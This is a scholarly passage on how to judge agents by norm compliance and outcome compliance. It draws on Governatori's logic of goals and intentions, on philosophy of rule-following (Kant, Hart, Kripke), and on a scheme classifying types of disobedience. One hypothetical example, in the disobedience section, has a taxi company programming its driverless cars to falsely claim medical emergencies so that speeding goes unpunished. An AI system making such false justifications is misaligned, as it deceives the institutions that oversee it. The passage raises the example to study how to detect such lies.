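| Goal | Visit John | Visit John |
| Intention | Visit parents | Visit John |
| Social intention | Visit parents | Visit parents |

If Alice is a social agent, she goes to her parents' house in both cases, so an observer could not tell from where she went why she gave up visiting John. The third row shows that she had no choice in the first case, but in the second she could have visited John and decided not to. Governatori and colleagues' logic identifies the lawful option but leaves the agent or its designer to decide whether to take it.

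Both filters can apply to the same chain. If the law forbids Alice from visiting John and her parents are on holiday, her social intention is to watch a film, because a norm rules out her first choice and a belief rules out her second.

### A chain with four outcomes

Governatori and colleagues use a more abstract example to show all the attitudes coming apart. It has two outcome rules:

- First rule: a1 ⇒ b1 ⊙ b2 ⊙ b3 ⊙ b4
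- Second rule: a2 ⇒ b4

The facts are a1, a2, ¬b1 and O ¬b2. Both rules therefore apply, b1 is false, and the agent is obliged not to bring about b2.

The original example uses only letters, but we can give them meanings. Suppose a reader's book club has chosen a novel (a1). She would most like to buy a copy (b1). Failing that, she would photocopy the library's copy (b2), read it in the reading room (b3), or borrow another novel by the same author (b4). The novel is out of print, so she can't buy it, and the library forbids photocopying whole books. She also has a long train journey tomorrow (a2) and wants to borrow the other novel for it anyway.

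The first rule gives the following results:

- **Desires:** b1, b2, b3 and b4 are all desires, because the rule applies and no rule supports the opposite of any of them.
- **Goal:** b1 is the goal, because it comes first. It doesn't matter that b1 is false, since beliefs don't override goals.
- **Intention:** b1 is not an intention, because it is false. The agent moves to b2 and finds nothing in its beliefs against it, so b2 is the intention. The chain yields no further intentions, because the agent has no reason to think b2 is out of reach.
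- **Social intention:** The facts rule out b1 and the obligation rules out b2, so the social intention is b3. The agent has no reason to go on to b4.

In this example, the paper says that b1 is not an intention because it is desired. This seems to be a slip, since under the paper's definitions the reason is that b1 is false.

The second rule contains only b4, and nothing counts against it. This makes b4 a desire, a goal, an intention and a social intention, even though the first rule made it only a desire. So the reader who keeps the library's rules reads the novel in the reading room and borrows the other one for the train. Without the train journey, she would have accepted borrowing the other novel but not planned to do it.

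### Why a desire or goal need not become an intention

Governatori and colleagues prove that every goal is a desire, and show that a desire need not be a goal and that neither has to become an intention. In the example, the reader desires to read in the reading room (b3) but doesn't intend to, because photocopying ranks higher and is physically possible. Buying the novel (b1) is her goal but not her intention, because she can't do it. They compare the second case to having a "plan B", where an agent that can't get what it most wants should commit to the next option and not waste effort on the first.

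An agent can also intend something that it doesn't desire. Suppose Alice usually likes to have friends round on Fridays, but when she is tired she has a stronger preference to be alone. If she has guests, she would like to order a takeaway. This Friday she is tired, but her friends have already arrived, so she can't intend to be alone. She instead intends to have guests and order a takeaway, even though her stronger preference to be alone had removed having guests from her desires.

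In such a case the agent is certain to succeed, because what it intends is already true. Some other theories rule this out by requiring that a goal be something the agent has not yet achieved. Governatori and colleagues do not require this, so anyone who uses their system to judge an agent should check which of its outcomes were true before it acted.

Belief rules can create further desires and goals. John loves chocolate, and Alice usually takes him a box when she visits, so her desire to visit him creates a desire to take him chocolate. If this always happened, an agent would want every expected effect of its plans. A patient who goes to the dentist expects pain, but a painless visit wouldn't disappoint her. Governatori and colleagues agree that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect, and a designer can block these unwanted desires by giving priority to other rules. An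 observer judging whether an agent has succeeded must also distinguish the outcomes it intends from the side effects it expects. If Alice visits John but forgets the chocolate, she has still achieved her first choice.

### How long it takes to compute the attitudes

A large organisation may have thousands of rules, so it matters how quickly a computer can work out what follows from them. Governatori and colleagues measure the size of a theory, S, by counting its rules and every occurrence of a literal, which is a basic statement or its negation. With John away, Alice's theory has two facts, four literals in the outcome rule, two literals in the belief rule, and two rules, so S is 10. Governatori and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find the conclusions in time O(S), which means the time grows at most in proportion to S. They also prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning it finds only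 conclusions that follow, and complete, meaning it finds all of them.

The algorithm first makes four copies of each outcome rule, one for each attitude. It then uses the facts one by one to simplify the rules. Whenever it proves or refutes a statement, it deletes whatever that result makes irrelevant. For example, once it has established that Alice can't visit John, it removes "visit John" from the copies for intentions and social intentions. "Visit parents" is then first in both copies, while the copy for desires still has all three outcomes. Each deletion makes the theory smaller without changing its remaining conclusions.

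This is a good result, since Governatori and colleagues say that most comparable systems take exponential time. But it applies only after someone has translated the organisation's rules and preferences into logic, which they describe as notoriously hard. The logic also has no variables, so a rule about any reader borrowing any book needs a separate copy for each pair of reader and book. A library with 1,000 readers and 10,000 books would need 10 million copies, and the running time grows linearly with the size of that larger theory.

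The logic doesn't represent time either. It can't express that an agent should keep pursuing a goal until it succeeds, or that it should drop the goal afterwards. In the phone company example, it can express a preference for repairing the line over lending the customer a mobile phone, but not a wish for the line to stay repaired.

### From commitments to a verdict

The attitudes describe what an agent is committed to, but not whether it succeeds. In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, the term "outcome compliance" appears only in an appendix, where Governatori and colleagues formalize their eyeglass factory example. They explain that a theory is outcome compliant if "it reaches some set of objectives".

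In the formal version of the factory, an outcome rule makes finished eyeglasses an intention, and belief rules describe the steps that produce them. The theory therefore proves "eyeglasses" twice, once as the firm's intention and once as a fact. In 2018 Olivieri and colleagues gave an abstract example with the same structure, in which the outcome is both wanted and derived as a fact. They compare a derivation to a trace of a process, because each step depends on earlier steps just as a task depends on the tasks before it.

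It is less clear how many outcomes the agent must reach. "Some set of objectives" could mean only a few of them, but *Compliant Business Process Design by Declarative Specifications* (Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) describes a compliant situation as one in which the agent can reach "all her outcomes" without violating the norms. This can hardly mean every outcome on every chain, because Alice would then have to visit John, visit her parents and watch a film, when she wanted the last two only as substitutes. The doctoral thesis *Compliance by Design* also starts from sequences of "alternative acceptable outcomes". When Olivieri and colleagues describe how to turn a theory into a business process diagram, they treat the outcomes on one chain as exclusive choices.

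The most natural way to combine these statements is to require one outcome from each chain:

An agent is outcome compliant in a run if, for every outcome chain that applies to it, the run brings about at least one outcome on that chain that the agent was committed to.

This wording is reconstructed from the examples and descriptions above and is not the researchers' own definition. It seems to need an exception for chains on which a stronger preference has overridden every outcome. Such a chain should no longer count, because the agent has decided against everything on it.

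The definition also covers partial success. If the phone company has one chain for the repair and another for the refund, and only repairs the line, it is not outcome compliant, but an observer can report that it satisfied one chain out of two. On the weaker reading of "some set of objectives", the repair alone might be enough for outcome compliance.

The verdict depends on what "committed" means. Governatori and colleagues describe intentions and social intentions as two degrees of commitment, and in the factory example they choose intentions. Alice intends to visit John, but the law forbids it. If we judge her by her intentions, she fails when she obeys the law and visits her parents instead. If we judge her by her social intentions, she fails when she visits John illegally, although she got what she wanted. Using social intentions would build the norms into the outcome verdict, so visiting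 John would count against her twice, as a norm violation and as a failure to reach her outcome.

It seems better to judge outcomes by the commitment the agent acts on. A social agent acts on its social intentions, so if Alice obeys the law, she reaches her outcome by visiting her parents. An agent that disregards the norms acts on its plain intentions, so if Alice breaks the law, she reaches her outcome by visiting John and fails only the norm standard.

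Social intentions are also stricter than norm compliance. In the formal version of the factory, the new norm forbids the laser outright, but wearing goggles compensates for using it, so a firm that uses the laser with goggles is norm compliant. Governatori and colleagues point out that, with respect to the laser, this firm is intention compliant but not social-intention compliant. The filter for social intentions removes anything forbidden, even if the agent will compensate for the violation, so a firm that acted only on social intentions would not use the laser at all.

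An agent that can't decide what to do is a difficult case. When John is ill and Alice can't decide whether to visit him, neither of her two chains gives her an intention. If she then watches a film, she has reached an outcome she finds acceptable but never committed to, so she is not outcome compliant. This may seem harsh, but if she only had to fulfil whatever commitments she has, she would count as compliant because she has none.

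Mistaken beliefs also make it harder to tell whether an agent has reached its outcomes. Suppose Alice goes to visit John, not knowing that he is away, and finds nobody at his house. She has failed if she then goes home, but if she goes on to see her parents, she has fulfilled the intention she formed when she discovered that he was out. An observer therefore needs to know what she was committed to at each step. The logic can derive her new intention once the new fact is added, but Governatori and colleagues leave for later work a full account of how agents reconsider their intentions.

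### Whether an agent can always settle for less

An agent that is allowed to fall back on lower choices seems to have an easy way to succeed. Alice could add "do nothing" to the end of her chain so that she always had an acceptable outcome available. If every agent did this, we would learn almost nothing from outcome compliance.

The definition prevents the crudest version of this trick, because Alice can't move down the chain whenever she likes. If John is away but she knows her parents are at home, she is committed to visiting them. Watching a film is then acceptable to her but is not an intention, so she fails if she stays at home. However, this safeguard depends on her beliefs. If she concludes too quickly that her parents are out, watching a film becomes her intention and she passes.

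A better answer is to report the rank of the outcome she reached as well as the verdict. We can then compare it with the best rank that was actually possible, and with the best that was possible without breaking a norm:

| Situation | What Alice does | Rank reached | Best possible rank | Best lawful rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John is away. | She visits her parents. | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| John is away. | She watches a film because she wrongly believes her parents are out. | 3 | 2 | 2 |
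| The law forbids visits to John. | She visits her parents. | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The law forbids visits to John. | She visits John. | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Alice is outcome compliant in all four rows if we judge her by the commitment on which she acts, but the ranks show how the rows differ. In the second, she made a mistake and finished one place lower than she lawfully could have. In the third, she did as well as the law allowed, but finished one place lower because she obeyed it. In the fourth, she did better than the law allowed, so she must have broken it. An agent that had "do nothing" as its last choice and always ended up there would pass every time, but with the lowest rank on its chain.

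An observer needs only the run and the chain to find the rank the agent reached. The other two columns take more work because the observer has to find out what the agent could have done and which norms applied. The observer can't tell from the rank whether the agent reached the outcome through its own efforts or by luck.

Ranks don't measure how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. Alice might like visiting her parents almost as much as visiting John and find films very dull, or she might barely care which of the three she does. This becomes a problem when an agent has several chains. If one company gets its first choice on repairs and its third on refunds, while another gets its second choice on both, we can't tell from the ranks alone which did better. We would also need to know how much each outcome is worth to each company.

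The ranking also has to be set before the run. Otherwise an agent could wait to see what happened and then rank that outcome first. This is less of a danger when the agent's designer writes the chains, which Governatori and colleagues say is typical.

But even a chain written in advance can be unambitious. If the only outcome on Alice's chain is to stay at home, she gets her first choice every time she stays at home. She could not have done better by her own standard, so anyone who wants to say she achieved too little needs someone else's ranking. The bicycle courier's employer has one, for example, because he wants the parcel delivered even if the courier would have settled for less.

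## The difference between obeying a rule and merely acting in line with it

An agent can reach its goal by luck, and it can also keep a norm for reasons unrelated to it. Immanuel Kant's example, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. He may be honest only because cheating would lose him customers. Kant says that a shopkeeper with this motive acts in conformity with duty but not from duty.

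If the norm is never to overcharge, the shopkeeper is norm compliant. His reasons don't appear in the run, but we need them to predict whether he will overcharge a tourist who will never come back.

Kant held that experience can never make us certain that anyone has acted purely from duty, because a hidden self-interested motive may have been at work. This applies to our own actions too, so asking the shopkeeper about his motive wouldn't settle whether he acted from duty.

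### Conformity, compliance and the internal point of view

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz drew a similar distinction for reasons in general. *The Methods of Normativity* (Hass, 2017) illustrates it with a driver at a red light, who conforms to the law if she stops only because her passenger asks her to, and complies with it if she stops because the law requires it. Raz's "compliance" is stricter than norm compliance, which corresponds to his "conformity", so "obeying" is a less confusing word for the stricter idea.

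Raz held that most reasons call only for conformity. If your friend needs help and you give it for some unrelated reason, your friend has still been helped. Rules may be different, because on Raz's account in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999), a rule combines a reason to do something with an "exclusionary" reason not to act on some of the considerations that compete with it. For example, a company under a court order to delete data has a reason to delete it and a reason not to act on the thought that the data might be useful.

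Hass argues that Raz's theory commits him to requiring obedience, because if a rule excludes enough other reasons, the rule itself is the only reason left to act on. For this to work, the rule must exclude other reasons for following it as well as reasons against. If it excluded only reasons against deleting the data, the company could still delete it to save storage costs. Hass also acknowledges that Raz wavers between requiring obedience and requiring only that people act in line with the rule.

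Hass then objects to the requirement itself, because he doubts that people can isolate one reason and act on it alone. He compares this to judging Kipling's poem "The White Man's Burden" by its metre while ignoring its racism, which would mean misunderstanding the poem. The objection seems strong against a demand that the driver stop only for the law. It seems weaker against a demand that the law would have been enough to make her stop, even if she also stopped because her passenger was nervous. Hass credits the philosopher Dan Goldstick with a simpler view, that a rule prescribes obedience but conformity is enough to satisfy it. This fits how police treat drivers, who don't get tickets for stopping at a red light for the wrong reason.

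In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H.L.A. Hart imagines an observer who watches traffic and learns that cars usually stop when the light turns red. To this observer, the light is a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. Drivers who accept the rule treat the light as a reason to stop, and they criticise themselves and others for failing to stop. Hart calls their attitude the internal point of view.

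Hart asks for less than Kant, because he thinks people can adopt the internal point of view out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, or a wish to do as everyone else does. But the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes does not adopt it, since he wants to know the law only to predict what will happen to him if he breaks it.

On Hart's account, an observer can also look at more than whether people keep the rule. A driver who runs a red light and then apologises probably accepts the rule she broke, although she may just want to avoid a fine. But Kaplan (2022) says in *The Internal Point of View* that we still lack an adequate account of the attitude of acceptance, despite all the discussion of it.

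### The rule-following problem

So far we have treated only the motive as uncertain, but Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) suggests that we may also be unsure which rule the behaviour matches. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and tests him on numbers up to 1,000. When the pupil goes further, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and thinks he is carrying on in the same way. His earlier answers fit "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that".

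Saul Kripke developed the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus", written ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose someone is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that matches addition on every sum she has done before but gives 5 for this one, so to be consistent she should have answered 5. She might reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

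Many different rules can fit the same record of behaviour. Suppose a rule specifies whether a driver should stop or go in each of 30 kinds of situation, and we have watched her in 10 of them. The rules that fit what we saw are the same for those 10 but can differ in the other 20, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. One might be "stop at every red light", and another "stop at red lights unless the road is empty". If the kinds of situation are unlimited, so is the number of rules that fit.

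An observer can reasonably prefer the simplest of these rules. Kripke accepts that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses. But it can help us find out whether the woman meant plus or quus only if there is a fact about which one she meant, and Kripke's sceptic denies that there is.

One reply is that the fact lies in her dispositions. She means plus if she is disposed to give the sum whenever someone asks. Kripke raises three difficulties:

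- Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them.
- She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, her dispositions match some other function, and the reply seems to imply that she is computing that function correctly.
- A disposition determines what she will answer, whereas a rule determines what she should answer.

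Defenders of the reply can appeal to what she would say with unlimited memory and no distractions. But they then have to specify these conditions without assuming that she means plus, or the explanation is circular.

The second difficulty is a practical one in inferring a norm from behaviour. If a driver misses stop signs when she is tired, her behaviour fits the rule "stop unless you are tired", and by that rule she has never done anything wrong. A compliance checker avoids this problem because it takes the norm from the traffic code, not from the driver. The problem therefore only slightly weakens a verdict that she broke the code, though a sceptic could still ask what the words of the code mean. It greatly weakens the claim that we know which rule she was following.

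Kripke found a different reply in Wittgenstein, based on community practice. If we consider the woman in isolation, no fact makes it true that she means plus. But other people can be justified in saying that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough. This gives us a standard for mistakes, since she can give an answer that the community rejects.

However, a community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask which function it means. If everyone makes the same slip in a long calculation, we want to say they are all mistaken, and agreement alone doesn't explain why. Someone who grows up alone on an island also seems able to follow a rule. Kripke answers that we can describe the islander as following rules if he passes the tests we apply to members of our community.

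Other philosophers, including John McDowell, think the sceptic asks for something nobody needs. Wittgenstein wrote that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it. On this view, someone with the right training simply sees what the rule requires. This may describe the rule-follower well, but it doesn't help an outsider work out which rule she has grasped.

### The counterfactual test

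Observers can still rule out many candidates by looking at cases where they give different results. If we suspect that an agent keeps a rule only because doing so serves its goal, we should ask whether it would still keep the rule if the rule stopped serving that goal. Here are four shopkeepers who all treat their regular customers fairly:

| Why he charges fair prices | Regular customer, inspector present | Tourist, inspector present | Tourist, no inspector |
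|---|---|---|---|
| He wants customers to return. | Fair | Overcharges | Overcharges |
| He fears a fine. | Fair | Fair | Overcharges |
| He thinks he ought to. | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| He has always done so and never thinks about it. | Fair | Fair | Fair |

The first column doesn't distinguish between the shopkeepers, but the other two columns identify the first and second shopkeepers. Some benchmarks for language-model agents make the same kind of comparison.

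The test doesn't separate the third shopkeeper from the fourth. It also doesn't rule out a motive that the observer hasn't thought to vary, such as a belief that God punishes cheats. Each new case adds only one entry to a finite record, so many rules will still fit the record.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the agent never obeyed the rule. A shopkeeper who charges a tourist fairly because he thinks he should might cheat if it earned him a thousand times as much. That would show that his honesty has a limit, but not that he had another motive when the sum was small. An agent may also break a rule it accepts because it has a better reason, as when a driver crosses a red light to let an ambulance through.

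In practice, an observer cannot repeat last Tuesday without the inspector, so they have to find or create a similar case. If the shopkeeper then guesses that the tourist is a researcher, he may charge a fair price for that reason alone.

### How a norm becomes an intention

Since the third and fourth shopkeepers charge the same prices in every case, we can only distinguish them by how they arrive at those prices. Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rosaria Conte and Giulia Andrighetto, who study social behaviour with computational models of the mind, have tried to describe this process. In *Norm Compliance. The Prescriptive Power of Normative Actions* (2013), Andrighetto and Castelfranchi argue that we have to study how people represent norms in their minds to understand how norms lead to action.

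Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, sets out the ideal path. Suppose a town requires shops to display the price per kilogram:

1. The shopkeeper recognises this as a norm, and not as a request or a piece of advice.
2. He works out that it applies to him, because he sells food by weight.
3. He adopts the goal of doing what the norm requires.
4. He considers his reasons for and against obeying, and decides.
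5. If he decides to obey, he forms an intention and puts up the prices.

The process can stop if he thinks the norm doesn't cover his shop, finds that it conflicts with another norm or one of his own goals, or can't carry it out. Even if he completes all five steps, he can violate the norm by accident, for example if the sign falls down overnight.

The third step distinguishes obeying a norm from acting in line with it by coincidence. An agent adopts someone else's goal when it takes on that goal because it believes the other has it. The motive may be selfish, as with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who satisfy their customers' wants to earn their own income. When an agent obeys a norm, it adopts the goal partly because it also knows that the authority wants it to. A shopkeeper who has never heard of the town's norm on displaying prices per kilogram, but displays them because they attract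 customers, has not adopted the town's goal and so acts in line with the norm without obeying it.

Castelfranchi goes further and says that accidental conformity doesn't satisfy a norm at all. His example is a pregnant woman on a bus who believes she has a right to a seat. If a passenger gets up because the bus has reached his stop, she gets the seat, but he has not acknowledged her right. This seems correct about what she wants from him, but it is less convincing as a general account of violation, because a driver who stops at a red light to please her passenger has not broken the law.

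In Castelfranchi's account, agents ideally obey a norm out of respect for the authority that issued it. Obeying to avoid punishment is second-best but still counts as obedience, so the account includes the shopkeeper who fears a fine. Agents also don't have to share the norm's purpose. A mother makes her child brush his teeth to prevent decay, while the child, who knows nothing about decay, does it to please her. He would presumably keep brushing even if decay stopped being a danger, as long as his mother still insisted.

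Much everyday obedience involves no deliberation. Drivers stop at a red light automatically, but Castelfranchi treats this as a shortcut that usually starts out as full deliberation and can return to it. Drivers who hear an ambulance's siren behind them, for example, may remember that crossing is forbidden and decide to cross anyway. The habitual shopkeeper might therefore count as obeying if his habit began with the norm and he could still recall it. He probably wouldn't if he had merely copied his father's prices.

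Sartor (2012), in *Intentional Compliance with Normative Systems*, objects that people can't comply with large bodies of law this way, because a legal system may contain hundreds of thousands of constantly changing norms, more than any citizen could memorise. Sartor argues that people instead form a general intention to comply with the system as a whole. When they learn, often from an expert, that the system requires a particular act, this intention gives them a reason to do it. A shopkeeper can intend to pay whatever tax he owes and let his accountant work out the amount.

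This changes the first steps of the path more than the later ones, since the shopkeeper still has to learn that he owes the tax and decide to pay it. Sartor adds that the general intention can rest on anything from self-interest to morality. To find out which, we would have to ask what the shopkeeper would do if obeying the law as a whole were no longer in his interest. Asking about a single tax wouldn't be enough, because even a self-interested shopkeeper may gladly pay one at a loss to stay on good terms with the authorities. His general intention also doesn't mean he is obeying every law he keeps. If an obscure regulation bans a chemical he has never heard of or used, he complies with it only by coincidence.

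### Outcomes that come about by luck

Goals raise a similar problem. Suppose a phone company intends to repair a customer's line on Friday, but on Thursday the wind blows a loose wire back into place. The company was committed to a working line, and the line now works, so anyone who checks only the run will conclude that the company succeeded. But the company did not achieve its goal, because it did nothing to restore the line.

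Requiring that the agent's intention cause the outcome isn't enough to exclude such cases, as Donald Davidson showed in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the man falls. His desire and belief cause what he wanted, but he does not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

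Davidson also describes a gunman who shoots at his victim and misses, but whose shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The gunman fired intentionally, and only the later events departed from his plan, whereas the climber did not let go intentionally.

Requiring the outcome to come about in the way the agent planned would exclude the case of the pigs, but it would also wrongly exclude a courier who takes an unplanned detour around roadworks and still delivers her parcel. It may also fail to exclude the climber, who could have planned to loosen his grip but lost his nerve a minute before he meant to do it.

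A more promising condition is that the agent guides what happens. If another street had been closed, the courier would have changed her route, whereas the climber's hands would have loosened even if he had decided to hold on. But an archer who aims well hits the target intentionally, even though she can't guide the arrow after releasing it. Davidson despaired of specifying the right kind of causal chain.

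Deviant chains can occur with norms too. A learner driver sees a red light and intends to stop, but the intention makes her so anxious that she stalls the engine, and the car stops at the line. She knew the norm, adopted it and formed the right intention, which caused the car to stop, but she didn't stop it in the way that a driver who obeys the light does.

### Four kinds of disobedience

An agent's reasons also matter when it breaks a norm. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, define disobedience as intentional norm violation and distinguish four types:

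| Type | Example | Attitude to publicity and punishment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time. | Wants to hide the violation and avoid punishment | Punish it, and check whether monitoring needs to improve. |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency. | Doesn't mind who knows, but expects no punishment | Record the violation, and waive or reduce the punishment. |
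| Civil disobedience | Activists post images of nipples that a platform bans, because the ban also affects material on breast cancer and breastfeeding. | Wants publicity and accepts punishment | Punish it, and record the protest for a review of the rule. |
| Trolling | A rich owner's car always exceeds the speed limit, to show that fines don't matter to him. | Wants publicity and punishment | Punish it, exclude it from the review of the rule, and consider changing the punishment. |

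Counterfactual questions help separate these types. The taxi on the empty road would probably slow down if a police car appeared, while the taxi with the sick passenger would not. The activists would have no reason to protest if the platform changed its rule. Raising the speed limit would not satisfy the rich owner, whose car exceeds the limit whatever it is.

An institution usually can't observe these alternatives, so Slavkovik and colleagues propose that it classify each violation from the evidence and the agent's own account. It first works out which norms applied and whether the agent broke any of them, and tries to obtain any missing information. It then takes the first category that fits:

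1. **Justified exception:** the agent offers a justification, the institution finds it valid, and its policy allows a waiver.
2. **Unintentional violation:** the agent has a valid excuse, meaning that it was not in a position to obey.
3. **Civil disobedience:** the agent declares the violation publicly, gives a valid explanation, presents it as a protest against the rule, and accepts punishment.
4. **Trolling:** the agent declares the violation publicly, offers no argument, and shows signs of provocation and of wanting to be punished.
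5. **Direct violation:** everything else.

An argument meets the minimum standard of validity if it is relevant, fits the recorded account of events, and does not contradict reliable evidence. A witness can show that an agent broke the rule but not that it wanted an audience, so being seen does not by itself make the violation civil disobedience or trolling.

A justified exception in this scheme is still a violation. The taxi with the sick passenger violates the speed limit, but the institution decides not to punish it. Slavkovik and colleagues keep the norms separate from the enforcement policy so that the violation stays on record, and the taxi fails a strict check of norm compliance even though nobody blames it. In the dog version of the fence example, by contrast, the ban on fences didn't apply to the dog's owner, so she violated nothing.

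The last category is the least satisfactory, because it includes agents that don't fit its description. A driver who missed a speed sign hidden behind a tree, but can't prove it was hidden, counts as a direct violator, although she never intended to break the limit. So does a robot guide dog that refuses an order to walk its owner into traffic, if the policy doesn't allow a waiver. Slavkovik and colleagues also leave out whistleblowers, who may break a rule for the public good but want to stay anonymous.

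They argue for the scheme from examples and have not tested it on real cases. One risk is that agents will learn which arguments work. A taxi company could program its cars to report a medical emergency whenever they speed, and the institution would need evidence about the passengers to catch the lie. Records of other trips would also help, because a car that speeds just as often with healthy passengers is probably not speeding for the sick ones.

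## Why an agent can satisfy one standard and fail the other

Both driverless taxis broke the speed limit on the way to their goals. The one on the empty road could have kept to the limit and arrived a few minutes later, but the one with the sick passenger may have had no lawful way to reach the hospital in time. To describe this difference, we have to look at the runs each taxi could have produced as well as the one it did produce.

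### Two sets of runs

Let R be the set of all runs an agent could produce from its starting point. Let N be the set of runs in R that comply with the norms, and G the set of runs in R that reach the agent's goal. A joint success is a run in both sets, N ∩ G.

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) likewise defines the set of goals that a sequence of actions satisfies separately from the set of obligations it violates.

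N and G can overlap completely, partly or not at all. Suppose a borrower must return a library book by the 14th. Here are four goals she might have:

| Her goal | How the sets lie | What this means for her |
|---|---|---|
| To read the book on a train on the 20th | N and G do not overlap. | She can't keep the rule and reach her goal. |
| To finish reading the book | N and G overlap in part. | She can do both, but neither guarantees the other. |
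| To return the book before term ends on the 30th | N lies inside G. | If she keeps the rule, she reaches her goal. |
| To return the book by the 7th | G lies inside N. | If she reaches her goal, she keeps the rule. |

When none of an agent's possible runs both keeps the rules and reaches the goal, better planning won't help an agent that wants both. It has to give up the goal, break the rule or change the situation. The borrower could renew the loan, which would make more of her possible runs compliant, or buy her own copy, which would give her runs she didn't have before. The eyeglass manufacturer also changed its situation when it bought goggles.

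If every run that complies with the norms also reaches the goal, the agent only has to follow the rules to succeed. But when the norms only forbid actions, the agent can comply by waiting, so compliance guarantees the goal only if the goal comes about without the agent's help. If the goal does need the agent's help, the norms have to require something that brings it about.

If G lies inside N, an agent that ignores the rule still keeps it whenever it reaches its goal. Designers sometimes arrange this on purpose, for example with metro gates that open only for passengers with tickets. Slavkovik and colleagues call such systems regimented. They warn that designers will be tempted to regiment more of life as it moves online, and that making norms impossible to break can violate people's rights and make society less safe. For example, a speed limiter would have prevented the taxi from speeding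 for its sick passenger.

Even when it is possible to keep the rules and reach the goal in the same run, an agent may rarely do both. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents follow unstated social norms while carrying out tasks, therefore reports how often an agent reaches the goal, keeps the norm, and does both. The first two rates give only a range for the third. If an agent reaches the goal in 80 of 100 scenarios and keeps the norm in 70, it could do both in as few as 50 or as many as 70. The total is 50 if it never misses the goal and breaks the norm in the same scenario, and 70 if it breaks the norm every time it misses the goal.

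### Five causes of divergence

Suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel by noon. The town has banned couriers from a street beside a school, so the lawful way to the customer is a longer bypass. She could fail one of the standards for any of these reasons:

- No compliant route exists. A flood has closed the bypass, and the school street is the only way through.
- A compliant route exists but costs more. The bypass is open, but she takes the school street because it is faster.
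- She can keep the rule by doing nothing. She stays at the depot, where she breaks no rule and delivers no parcels.
- She doesn't know the rule or misjudges the facts. She has never heard of the ban, or she mistakes the school street for the next one along.
- She lacks the skill or the luck. She takes the bypass but loses her way, or a lorry breaks down in front of her.

Boella and Van der Torre (2004), in *Fulfilling or violating obligations in normative multiagent systems*, sort the reasons why agents fulfil or violate obligations into motivations, abilities and beliefs. Most of the courier's reasons fit. Taking the faster street or staying at the depot is a matter of motivation, failing to get through the flood or losing her way is a matter of ability, and not knowing about the ban is a matter of belief. The broken-down lorry fits none of the three, since she may have wanted the right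 things, known the facts and driven well.

These causes call for different remedies. A larger fine might stop a courier who uses the school street to save time, but it can't reopen a flooded road, and it won't influence a courier who has never heard of the ban and needs a road sign. Slavkovik and colleagues treat unintentional violations as evidence that agents can't easily tell which norms exist or to whom they apply. If many couriers break the ban by mistake, the town should probably check its signs before changing the fines.

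A delivery driver who stays at the depot complies with the ban vacuously, because she does nothing that could break it. A fine for breaking the ban can't correct this, so her employer also has to check whether she makes her deliveries.

If the courier made a sound decision and the parcel was late through bad luck, nothing needs to be corrected. A single late parcel doesn't show that she chose the wrong route, so we need to know how likely she was, when she set out, to deliver on time.

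### The courier's choice

Suppose the courier knows the following when she leaves:

| Option | Chance of delivering by noon | Keeps the ban | Chance of joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| School street | 0.95 | No | 0 |
| Bypass | 0.70 | Yes | 0.70 |
| Stay at the depot | 0 | Yes | 0 |

If she only wants to maximise her chance of delivering on time, she takes the school street and breaks the rule. One time in 20 she will still be late and fail both standards.

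If she cares only about the rule, she is indifferent between the bypass and the depot, because she is certain to keep the ban either way. She might toss a coin, which would give her a 0.35 probability of delivering on time.

She could instead treat the ban as a side constraint, a rule that limits what she may do to reach her goal. She then rules out the school street and takes the bypass, the best remaining option. She will still be late three times in ten, although she made the best lawful choice.

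An agent that maximises its chance of joint success also takes the bypass. But if a flood closes the bypass, its chance of joint success is 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer staying at the depot to taking the school street. An agent that treats the ban as a side constraint stays at the depot. Aiming for both kinds of success in the same run therefore doesn't determine what an agent should do when it can't achieve both.

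### Why a fixed penalty can stop working

Many systems try to make an agent keep a rule by penalising violations. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 1 to the courier, a late one is worth 0, and using the school street costs her a penalty p on the same scale. The school street is then worth 0.95 − p on average, and the bypass is worth 0.70. She prefers the school street if:

0.95 − p > 0.70, or p < 0.25

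The penalty therefore deters her only if it is above 0.25. With a penalty of 0.30, for example, the school street is worth 0.65, and she takes the bypass.

If heavy traffic reduces her chance of arriving on time by the bypass to 0.60, she uses the school street, which is still worth 0.65. The penalty would now have to be above 0.35 to deter her. The rule, the penalty and the school street have not changed, but the lawful alternative has become worse. A courier who treats the ban as a side constraint would take the bypass even if traffic reduced her chance of arriving on time to 0.10.

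More generally, let s be the chance of success if the agent breaks the rule, b its best chance if it keeps the rule, and V the value of success. The penalty must be above V(s − b) for the agent to keep the rule. If the parcel is urgent and worth twice as much as usual, the original threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.50.

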